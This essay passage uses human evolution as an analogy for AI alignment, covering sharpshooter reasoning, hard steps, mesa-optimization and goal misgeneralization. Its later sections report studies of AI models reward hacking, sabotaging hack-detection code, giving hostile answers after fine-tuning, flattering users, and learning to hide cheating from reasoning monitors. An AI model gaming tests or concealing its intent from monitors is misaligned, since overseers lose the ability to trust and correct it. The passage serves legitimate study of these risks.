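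Simulations allow many more reruns. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend them for AI systems, because researchers can watch behaviour develop under different conditions without first deciding what the system's goal is. They admit that the results are only as reliable as the simulation is realistic. For human evolution, a realistic simulation would depend on facts about ancient populations that we mostly don't have.

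Testing what living people aim at is much easier. Suppose a clinic guaranteed a man a thousand descendants through donated sperm, whatever else he did. If he had wanted to raise a family only to spread his genes, he would no longer have a reason to raise one. Most men would probably still want to raise children themselves.

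## What a target named after the result can show

Nobody can rerun human evolution, so people often infer its aim from its results. This risks the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a joke about a man who fires at the side of a barn, finds the tightest cluster of holes and paints a target around it. He would have painted a target wherever the bullets had landed, so the target is not evidence of how well he shoots.

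The founders of the video service could make the same mistake in good faith. They had always hoped it would teach people something, and many outcomes would fit that hope. If users had taken up cooking instead of learning Korean, the founders might have been just as delighted, and just as sure that this was what they had hoped for.

### How much a match is worth

In the toy model, the designer picks a candidate with a score of 4 and then checks whether it is in the top tenth for some quality. If she named the quality before looking, the chance of a match is about 0.85 when the score tracks that quality and 0.10 when it doesn't, so a match favours tracking by about 8.5 to 1.

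Now suppose she can look at 20 independent qualities and announce any that came out well. If the score tracks none of them, the chance that she finds at least one match is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88.

If the score tracks one of the 20, the chance is

1 − 0.15 × 0.9<sup>19</sup> ≈ 0.98.

The ratio is only about 1.1, so her announcement is very weak evidence that the score tracks anything. Even if the score does track one of the 20 qualities, a designer who picks at random among the matches will name the right one only about 38% of the time.

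Real outcomes are rarely independent, so 20 of them may offer fewer chances of a lucky match than 20 independent ones would. But people seldom know how many outcomes they would have called a success.

A target named after the first result can still be used to test the second. Once the designer has named a quality, she can pick a new candidate with a score of 4 and check that quality alone. If the new candidate also matches, that match counts for the full 8.5 to 1.

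### Social status

Eli Tyre (2024), in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, questioned the usual story that the invention of condoms shows evolution failed to align humans. People pursue social status very successfully, although its markers, such as money, military success and scientific citations, differ enormously between cultures. Somehow our brains learn the local markers, and some people then spend decades on careers that would have made no sense to their distant ancestors. Because the drive for status seemed to have survived modern technology, Tyre became much less confident that evolution had failed.

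In the discussion that followed, *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status*, a reader objected that giving a system a goal through training should count as a success only if the trainers picked that goal. An AI might come to want paperclips and get better at obtaining them with each round of training, but that would be no achievement for a designer who wanted something else. Another reader thought that people can find some pattern afterwards in the goals of any system that wants coherent things, but that the hard part is choosing the pattern beforehand. Tyre agreed that a designer who aims at one thing and reliably gets another has not succeeded.

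If high-status ancestors raised more children, selection may well have favoured people who sought status, but it would have done so because of the children. If high status had led to smaller families for long enough, we would expect selection to have weakened the drive. So even if status-seeking is an adaptation, status was at best a proxy for reproductive success. The reader who raised the point about patterns guessed that the two are only weakly correlated today.

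Tyre had already raised a further doubt in a footnote, that what we call "social status" may be just those parts of ancestral status that carried over into modern life. If our ancestors' idea of status had ten parts and modern people still care about six, anyone who defines status by those six will find that all of it survived. When a reader asked how Tyre could tell a drive that had carried over well from one that modern life had distorted or cut down, Tyre replied, "Eye-balling it?"

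A vague target makes this problem worse. People put great effort into their video game characters or into following Taylor Swift, and we can count all of this as status-seeking if we define status loosely enough. Inclusive fitness has a precise definition, so we notice when people fail to pursue it. Another reader complained that whether a man sees his friends or works late, someone can say afterwards that he did it for status. Someone replied that the theory still predicts he will do one of the relatively few things likely to raise his status and none of the many that won't. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than saying he is aiming at status.

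Someone also asked why Tyre had picked status when romantic love, curiosity and altruism had also carried over. This is the problem of the 20 qualities. Tyre answered that curiosity leads people to interesting things without their planning to be as curious as possible, whereas some people make long-term plans to gain status. The distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if someone had drawn it before looking at which motives had lasted.

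Culture may also have adapted to the drive for status. One reader suggested that people gave schools, armies and companies ranks, titles and ceremonies because status motivates us. Culture changes faster than genes do, so some of the match between what people want and what modern life rewards may have come about because modern life changed to suit what people want.

### What the status case does support

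Tyre later called the essay badly written and replaced its claim with a narrower one, that evolution failed to make humans pursue inclusive fitness but could still make us want something abstract. Tyre's example is status, since people work for prestige even on internet forums where nobody ever sees anyone's face. Tyre thinks this is a counterexample to the view that evolution failed because it could only give us desires for things close to the senses, such as sweetness. Sexual attraction seems to work differently from status, since a man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive.

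This claim is much less vulnerable to the sharpshooter objection. To show that evolution can produce an abstract goal, Tyre needs only one example, and it doesn't matter which one or who chose it.

It matters whether status really is such a goal, and Byrnes doubts it. He imagines Bob, who at lunch wants to sit at the cool kids' table and at dinner dreams of being a movie star. We can describe both as status-seeking, but Bob may have no idea, even an unspoken one, that connects them. Byrnes thinks that people have an innate desire to be liked, which they learn to satisfy in many different ways. He suspects there may be no clear answer to whether this is a desire for status or for something that merely overlaps with it, because we may have shaped our idea of status to fit what people do. He also thinks evolution couldn't have given people a desire for inclusive fitness in the same way, because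 a person's inclusive fitness can't be observed until after they are dead.

Another reader separated four things that Tyre had treated as one: wanting something on the basis of a mental model of the world, making long-term plans for it, having a single purpose behind all those plans, and aiming at a precise target. People's pursuit of status shows that they can do the first two, but so do their plans to have children. A precise target would need a definition that doesn't depend on observing what people pursue. Fitness has such a definition in evolutionary theory, but the reader had never seen one for status.

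### Many objectives that fit one history

Even when a target has its own definition, the result can fit many other targets too. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* pointed out that the history of life is exactly what we would expect from a process that selects for copies of genes in DNA molecules. We would expect the same history if accurate simulations of DNA also counted as copies, or if any material that did the same job counted. Infinitely many other objectives fit equally well, because until now the only copies of our genes have been in ordinary DNA.

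They separate only in cases that have not happened yet:

| What counts as a copy | History so far | People replace DNA with another molecule | People move into simulations that include their DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real DNA only | High score | Zero | Zero |
| Real or simulated DNA | High score | Zero | High score |
| Anything that does DNA's job | High score | High score | High score |

The large human population is therefore no reason to prefer one of these objectives to another, just as we couldn't tell from a taste for honey whether someone wanted sweetness or energy. This doesn't weaken Cannell's claim about the past, since humans have done well by all three objectives, but it matters when people use the past to judge the future.

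When critics suggested that people might give up DNA, Cannell replied that the information was obviously what mattered, whatever its physical form. He added that future simulations of our ancestors might hold far more copies of it than exist today. A designer could want that, but nothing in the history of life favours information over molecules, and Cannell gave this answer when he needed one that would keep the score high. One critic warned that if we define DNA vaguely enough, we can interpret almost any future as a success for evolution.

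Cannell also warns readers against any definition of peak fitness that doesn't pick out whichever species is now "on top a giant heap of utility". Following this advice means choosing the definition to fit the result. A definition of fitness has to allow that the most impressive species on Earth might not be the fittest.

### The most extreme outcome of a search

TekhneMakre accused Cannell of a similar mistake, which is to pick out a very extreme result of a big search and then say that this result was the target all along. If we allow this, every search counts as having hit its target. TekhneMakre thinks the search that produced humans visibly had a different target, namely genes that become more common than their rivals.

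In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre separates two processes that people call evolution. *General Evolution* is the tendency of things that copy themselves well to become more common. A *Lineage Evolution* is the line of descent from the first living things to one species. Every living species has its own, and the size of the human population looks less remarkable when we consider how many other lineages there were. There are about 7,000 species of mammal, and one of them has to be the most numerous. If the logarithms of their population sizes were independent draws from a bell curve, we would expect the largest to be nearly four standard deviations above the average by chance alone.

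Cannell has a good defence against the charge that he chose humans because they had succeeded, because his opponents chose the species. Soares and others had used humans as their example because of our intelligence, and Cannell only asked how that example had turned out. The choice of measure is more open to question.

Cannell replied that species, like genes, replicate, vary and undergo selection, so both evolve. According to another reply in the same thread, humans are hardly the first species to reproduce a lot. Some species have always left more descendants than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did.

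Nobody invented selection between species to make humans look good, but by that standard humans have done badly so far. The ancestor of all mammals was successful because it gave rise to thousands of species, whereas humans have given rise to none, and our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Rodents, by contrast, make up about two fifths of all mammal species. To count eight billion people as a success of selection between species, Cannell would also need to show that such selection favours large populations, which it does not necessarily do.

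### Observers who were bound to be here

Unlike a sharpshooter, who could have painted his target somewhere else, we could not have chosen a different target from human intelligence, because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved.

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers probably could too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine one assumption behind this argument, that intelligence can't be very hard to evolve if it evolved here. They compare a case where intelligence develops on most planets with life to one where it takes so much luck that only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces it. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved.

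This is an *observation selection effect*. If we treat it as certain under both theories that intelligent life exists on our planet, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the observation does not favour either theory. Shulman and Bostrom also note that intelligence was not a goal of evolution. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. In many environments, selection would have favoured a smaller brain.

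Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is worthless as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room number is ten or lower.

According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone has a low room number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails, so your low number favours heads by 100 to 1. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence favours theories with more people like you, which favours tails by 100 to 1 before you look at your number. The two factors cancel, so you should consider heads and tails equally likely.

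The choice of assumption changes what we can conclude about intelligence. On the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, with intelligent beings as the group we are picked from, our intelligence is no evidence of how hard it was to evolve. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence raises the odds that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>. Even if all the other evidence favoured the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who reasoned this way should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not that hard. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence, and the objection seems reasonable.

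Cannell makes a related argument in a footnote. He thinks that civilisations which solve the alignment problem will probably create many simulations of their own history, whereas failed ones won't. Most people who seem to be in our position would then be in the history of a civilisation that succeeded. This argument is open to much the same objection, because it also depends on a prediction about what future civilisations will do, and Cannell had told his critics that predictions were not evidence.

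### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Some facts about evolution are informative whichever assumption we make, because we could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. We didn't need bats in order to exist, so finding them on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1.

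Intelligence in animals outside our line of ancestry is evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Biologists call the separate evolution of the same ability in different lineages *convergent evolution*.

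In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may instead be a hard step between the abilities of a crow and those of a human. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually good kind of nervous system to build on, which every later species inherited. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor.

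The evidence therefore rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve. It is strongest for basic learning, memory and tool use, and weakest for whatever abilities humans have that crows lack. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes this conclusion in a review of the question.

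### Hard steps

The timing of our arrival might be a further clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, he would have expected us to appear when the Earth was much younger. If it usually took far longer than ten billion years, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would have needed luck to do so before their stars died. He concluded that our evolution had depended on one or two *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the Sun will last.

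If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. On the planets that finish within the available time *T*, the average finishing time is

*T* × *n* / (*n* + 1).

With one hard step, the average finishing time on the lucky planets is halfway through the available time. With two steps it is 67% of the way through, and with four it is 80%. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain that later estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable put our arrival at 70% to 80%, which would fit more steps than Carter proposed. But the formula doesn't include how hard the steps are. Steps that normally take a hundred times the life of the Sun produce the same average finishing time as steps that take a million times as long. So even if the model is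 right, we can learn something from our arrival time about how many hard steps there were, but almost nothing about how hard they were.

Mills and colleagues doubt that hard steps are needed to explain our late arrival. Carter assumed that nothing in particular would have delayed us, but for much of its history the Earth was unsuitable for animals like us, partly because the air contained too little oxygen. If suitable conditions took billions of years to develop, humans could have appeared late without any step being improbable.

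People usually identify hard steps by looking for changes that seem to have happened only once. Popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues point out that a change can look unique for reasons other than being hard. The first species to undergo it may have kept rivals out by taking the available space, or destroyed the conditions that made the change possible. The change may also have happened several times, with only one line surviving.

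They illustrate the loss of evidence with the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. These began as bacteria that moved into a larger cell more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own bacteria in a similar way about 100 million years ago. Only three known species of *Paulinella* can capture sunlight, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known it existed.

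Humans may have removed some of the evidence about themselves by driving the Neanderthals to extinction, since that species might have had comparable intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether humans caused the extinction.

The lists of hard steps also have a sharpshooter problem, because everyone who wrote one already knew how evolution had turned out. Carter suggested one or two steps, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten in 1986, and later writers made other lists. The five popular candidates are spaced fairly evenly through the Earth's history, as the model predicts, and Mills and colleagues accept that this makes the model more plausible. But the spacing would be stronger evidence if Carter had named the five steps before anyone knew their dates.

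Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the model. If they are right that something like human intelligence was a probable outcome, Chalmers and Moravec's argument is stronger, but it still wouldn't follow that intelligence was the goal of selection. Oxygen in the air was also a probable outcome once certain bacteria began to release it as waste, and selection did not favour those bacteria for helping animals breathe.

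## Whether the match lasts when conditions change

Animals that breathe oxygen are poor at noticing when it runs out. The feeling of suffocation comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and a lack of oxygen adds little to it until the shortage is severe. This seldom matters, because anything that keeps oxygen out, such as a pillow over the face, usually also keeps carbon dioxide in. But a worker who climbs into a tank full of nitrogen breathes out carbon dioxide as usual, so he may feel fine until he passes out.

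Rising carbon dioxide has been a good proxy for falling oxygen for a very long time because the two almost always occurred together in our ancestors' surroundings. Sweetness was a good proxy for energy until chemists found sweeteners that contain none. To predict how long a match will last, we need to know what connects the proxy to the goal and what could break that connection.

### Cleaning robots

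Evan Hubinger and colleagues sort these connections into kinds in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a trained system that has an objective of its own. Let θ stand for the system's internal settings and π<sub>θ</sub> for the way it behaves with those settings. Training looks for

θ\* = arg max<sub>θ</sub> E[*O*<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)],

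which means the settings whose behaviour scores highest, on average, on the trainers' objective *O*<sub>base</sub>. The system behaves in whatever way scores highest on its own objective, *O*<sub>mesa</sub>. Training depends on *O*<sub>mesa</sub> only through the behaviour it produces, so *O*<sub>mesa</sub> could be anything that leads to good behaviour during training.

Their examples are robots that all clean floors well while they are in training.

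| What the robot pursues | Why it cleans in training | What ends the match |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible | Sweeping a floor cleans it | It gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again |
| Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | It finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil |
| Less stuff in existence | It believes that cleaning destroys the dirt | It learns that the dirt still exists |

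Hubinger and colleagues call the sweeping robot *side-effect aligned*, because clean floors are a side effect of what it wants to do, though not of the training, since the trainers kept this robot for its clean floors. The dust collector is *instrumentally aligned*, because cleaning is a means to its own end. The robot that wants less stuff is *suboptimality aligned*, because it behaves well only by mistake and would stop if it understood the world better. A system can also be suboptimality aligned because it has only thought of a simple plan that happens to suit its trainers, and not yet of the complicated plan that doesn't.

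People can end up with large families in the same three ways. One couple enjoys sex and has no contraception. The pyramid-building king wants his subjects to have children because he needs labourers. Another couple wants no children and relies on a lucky charm to prevent them. A census would show high fertility in every case, but the pill would change the first couple's behaviour, machines that could do the labourers' work would change the king's, and learning how conception works might change the second couple's.

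Sometimes neither goal causes the other, and a third thing advances both. A farmer who wants to be admired might grow a huge harvest, which impresses the neighbours and feeds ten children. If he later finds he can get more admiration by playing video games and gives up farming to do so, the children will go hungry.

### When a proxy holds

The dust collector will keep cleaning floors for as long as the floor is its best source of dust. Suppose each new source it finds has a 1% chance of being better than the floor. A robot that finds only 10 other sources has a 90% chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) of sticking to the floor. One clever enough to find 500 has less than a 1% chance (0.99<sup>500</sup>). Both robots have the same objective and started in the same room, but the match is much less likely to last in the more capable one.

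A proxy can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. One reason it can be safe is that nothing satisfies it without also achieving the goal. For example, nothing tastes like water and quenches thirst without containing water, so thirst has remained a good guide to when people need water, even in rich countries.

Trainers can try to remove the bad proxies by putting potted plants in the training rooms. This often works, but only if they think of the plants beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues describe a harder case. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that wants light and a system that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, which is enough to tell the two goals apart, but trainers who select on behaviour alone still can't choose between the systems.

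They conclude that most systems that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because only one of the objectives that training can't tell apart is the right one. But counting objectives doesn't tell us how likely each one is. As they discuss, training tends to favour simple solutions, and the right objective may be simpler than most of the others.

### Birth rates

For humans, the obvious measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put it at 2.25 for the world, down from 3.31 in 1990. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady in the long run. Africa, at 4.0, is the only region clearly above that level, according to Pew Research Center. Oceania is at 2.1, Asia at 1.9, and Latin America and the Caribbean at 1.8. The UN expects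 Africa's rate to fall to 2.0 by 2100.

World fertility may already be below replacement. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) reports that economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick reached this conclusion in a paper dated August 2026. The economists put the replacement level for the whole world nearer 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries, as IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) explains. They think the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection has it rising to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

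The population is still growing because so many people are young, but it would not grow for long at these fertility rates. If fertility settled at 1.6 children per woman and replacement stayed at 2.1, each generation would be about 24% smaller than the one before. Eight billion people would become about 530 million after ten generations. After about 27 generations, or roughly 800 years, the population would fall to five million, a number Cannell might still call a partial success.

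Falling birth rates count against evolution's success if we measure it by the number of people. They are less informative about relative fitness, which depends on who is having the remaining children.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

A reader of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argued that low fertility will correct itself because groups with few children will dwindle and groups with many, such as the Amish, will replace them. Cannell expects a similar correction within populations. He thinks evolution gave humans several layers of protection, so that if the ordinary drives stopped producing children, genes that make people consciously want descendants would spread.

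Jason Collins and Lionel Page worked out what this could mean for population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). UN forecasters assume that fertility in rich countries will settle around a long-run level. Collins and Page instead used a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. In their model, children from large families make up more of each generation, so fertility gradually rises and the world's population grows larger than the UN expects.

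How quickly could genes do this? In 2015, Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in how many children women in Britain and the Netherlands have. Suppose women in some country average 1.6 children with a variance of 1.7. The additive genetic variance is then about 0.17, and Fisher's theorem gives a gain of

0.17 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.11

children per woman in one generation. At that pace, fertility would take about five generations, or roughly 140 years, to get back above 2.1. By comparison, the world's fertility fell by more than one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, which is little more than a single generation. Selection on genes is pushing in the other direction at about a tenth of that speed.

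The calculation also assumes that the same genes will keep having the same effects. Tropf and colleagues later found that genetic influences on family size differ between countries and between generations. This makes sense if, for example, a gene that makes people careless with contraception has no effect where nobody uses it. In 2023, Iain Mathieson and colleagues found 43 regions of the genome associated with having more children or being childless, so selection has genetic variation to act on, but the individual effects are small.

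Families pass on habits and beliefs as well as genes, and these can spread faster. They can also fail to stick. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues made this point against Collins and Page's kind of forecast in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). Suppose women in a high-fertility group have four children each, a share *r* of those children keep the group's ways, and nobody joins from outside. With replacement at 2.1, the group's size changes in each generation by a factor of

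*r* × 4 ÷ 2.1.

The group grows only if it keeps more than 52.5% of its children. If it keeps half, it shrinks by about 5% per generation, even though parents have nearly twice as many children as they need to replace themselves. If its fertility falls to three, the group has to keep 70%. Arenberg and colleagues point out that fertility is now falling in high-fertility groups too.

The Amish easily pass this test today. They have large families, keep most of their children in the church and double their numbers about every 20 years. There are about 400,000 of them, so at that rate there would be eight billion in just under 300 years. That seems unlikely, since about a dozen generations of Amish would have to resist everything that has lowered fertility elsewhere.

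Another reader of Cannell's essay doubted that genes are the main thing changing. This reader argued that if evolution could easily have made people want more children for their own sake, it would have done so long ago, so the differences between groups today are probably mostly cultural. If so, every high-fertility group is open to outside influence, though some resist it better than others. That seems right for the next century or two. Over thousands of years, though, selection would probably favour people who want children whatever the alternatives, provided that people still reproduce through genes.

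### What Cannell and his critic counted as evidence

One critic of Cannell described two possible worlds to pin down their disagreement. In World A, human drives lead to reproduction only if conditions are similar enough to the ancestral ones and people don't have too much power to change them. In World B, the drives will still lead to reproduction even if people can upload their minds or build virtual worlds. The critic thought we probably live in World A and asked what observations could settle the question.

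The critic pointed out that birth rates in most developed countries have long been low, and that people seem to have fewer children as they get richer and better educated. The critic added that rich people buy yachts instead of having as many children as they can, and that most people building advanced AI aren't doing it to spread their genes. Nearly everyone whose opinion the critic knew wanted to move beyond biological life, though the critic admitted that this sample might not be typical. The critic counted the few people who do try to maximise their fitness as weak evidence for World B.

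Cannell answered that the ancestral environment ended about 10,000 years ago and that the human population has exploded since. He gave little weight to the opinions of the critic's acquaintances, because the opinions of people in 1900 would have been a poor guide to 2023. He also noted in his essay that forms of the condom are at least 5,000 years old and many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives.

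His point about the last 10,000 years is a good one, because farming and cities were enormous changes and human drives still produced children. But these changes mostly didn't affect the connection between those drives and having children. A farmer in ancient Egypt who wanted sex, food and a respectable household still ended up with children, whether or not he wanted many. Cheap and reliable contraception changed that connection directly, and most people have had it for only two or three generations. The robot that collects dust could likewise work in a thousand different rooms without a problem if none of them had a potted plant.

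Cannell is right to discount what people say about uploading their minds, but birth rates show what people have already done. They are evidence for World A, though not overwhelming evidence, since most people still have children when they could easily have none. The critic guessed that a future in which humans did well would achieve about 1% of what evolution could have got from it. Cannell did not consider that a failure, and suggested that they might disagree only about terminology.

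### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can quickly change the conditions a trained system faces. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, the coin-collecting game that Ward and colleagues later used in their test of intention. They trained a player with the coin always at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the player often ran past it, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before but heading for the wrong place. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels made this mistake much less common.

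In another of their games, the player earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce, so picking up a key was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the player kept collecting keys long after it had enough for all the chests. This closely resembles what happened with the taste for sugar.

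A commenter on Cannell's essay expected sceptics to dismiss CoinRun by arguing that such a simple program could not have understood what its trainers wanted. That argument is harder to make about later experiments with large language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for programming help with insecure code, without saying that it is insecure. When they then asked the model selected questions on unrelated subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did.

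In a comparison experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples learned to write the same code but gave hardly any hostile answers. So two models can learn the same behaviour in training and act very differently afterwards, depending on what the behaviour seemed to be for.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Such cheating is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried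 to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

A test by Google DeepMind separated doing what a user suggests from achieving what the user wants, which usually go together. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 67.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, but only 36.0% when researchers added plausible but wrong advice. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered some of the loss. Like Alice with her button, the model may have had the right aim but believed wrong information, so the result does not necessarily mean that it cares more about obedience than about success.

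### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. This reasoning is a useful proxy for what a model is doing, but only as long as nothing makes the two differ.

Google had an accident that shows what such a push can do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the safety work on Google's new model, and the figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During a small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run:

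- Words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions had risen by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention had gone from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had reduced hacking, as the developers wanted. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk.

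Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), they used one model to read another's reasoning and flag plans to cheat. This worked far better than looking only at the other model's actions. But when they trained the monitored model to avoid being flagged, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

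Google now avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to passages Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Such a policy is easier to adopt than to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident, at least the second at Anthropic, that affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Zvi thinks that pressure on this scale has not yet made written reasoning much less useful, though other factors are making it harder to rely on.

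### Genomes and networks

None of these experiments involved natural selection, and some writers think that evolution provides no further evidence. They reject the argument that, because evolution built human brains that then gained abilities much faster than evolution could act, training might produce AI systems that do the same. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* replies that humans gained abilities this quickly for reasons specific to evolution.

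Quintin Pope explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that selection shaped the brain's learning rules and basic drives, and each brain then learned nearly everything else for itself. For most of our history, almost all of that knowledge was lost when the person died. Once people could pass on a lot of what they knew through language and culture, their abilities rose quickly while their genes hardly changed. AI developers don't throw away what a system has learned every few decades, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause. To reproduce the jump, they would have to build a learner with goals unrelated to their own, give it vastly more opportunity to learn than they had used in designing it, and leave it unsupervised.

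Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, focus on how much control evolution and training each have. Selection can affect behaviour only through the genome, while training adjusts every connection in a network. The 8% of our genome that selection seems to preserve could fit in about 60 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take 200,000 times as much space. Training also makes adjustments far more often. A commenter on Cannell's essay compared one evolutionary step every 20 years with one training step every second or less. At one step per second, a training run would take about four hours to complete as many steps as our species has had generations.

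Barnett and colleagues therefore compare training to the learning within one person's life, and argue that you do get what you train for. If someone grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest, we can predict with some confidence that they will think so too. Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and that these systems rarely, if ever, turn out to be plotting against anyone.

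Evolution is a poor guide to how closely training can shape a system, because it works through the genome, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 as an "information funnel" that training lacks. But trainers can have fine control over a network without knowing which objective to put there. Training adjusted every connection in the CoinRun player, and the player still headed for the end of the level, because nothing in its training levels distinguished the end from the coin. The prediction about lending likewise applies to someone who stays at home, and would be less reliable if that person moved to a city where all their friends worked in banks.

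The everyday good behaviour of AI systems shows that the match has survived the changes users have made so far. It is weaker evidence that the match would survive changes that gave a system an easier way to get what it was trained to pursue. Cannell's 10,000 years of growing populations is similar evidence, with the same limit.

Others reply that AI systems are becoming more like the human case. Models now do a great deal of reasoning between training updates, so training directly shapes less of what they work out. Byrnes, who wrote *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* partly in response to Pope, expects future systems to keep learning and inventing things on their own, as humans did, and is mostly pessimistic about whether their motives will hold up. If he is right about how they will learn, the human precedent will become more relevant, though still only a single case.

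Cannell instead compares natural selection to the whole AI industry, in which successful designs spread and unsuccessful ones disappear, and compares training to what a brain learns in its lifetime. One of his readers objected that selection corrects its own failures, because people who leave more descendants automatically become more common, whereas no such process makes AI systems more common when they are good for people.

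Cannell answered that ideas compete too, and that the people who build AI have values shaped by thousands of years of culture. But competition between AI systems favours those that people choose to use, and that choice is itself a proxy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in trials had seemed to like the update, but it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.
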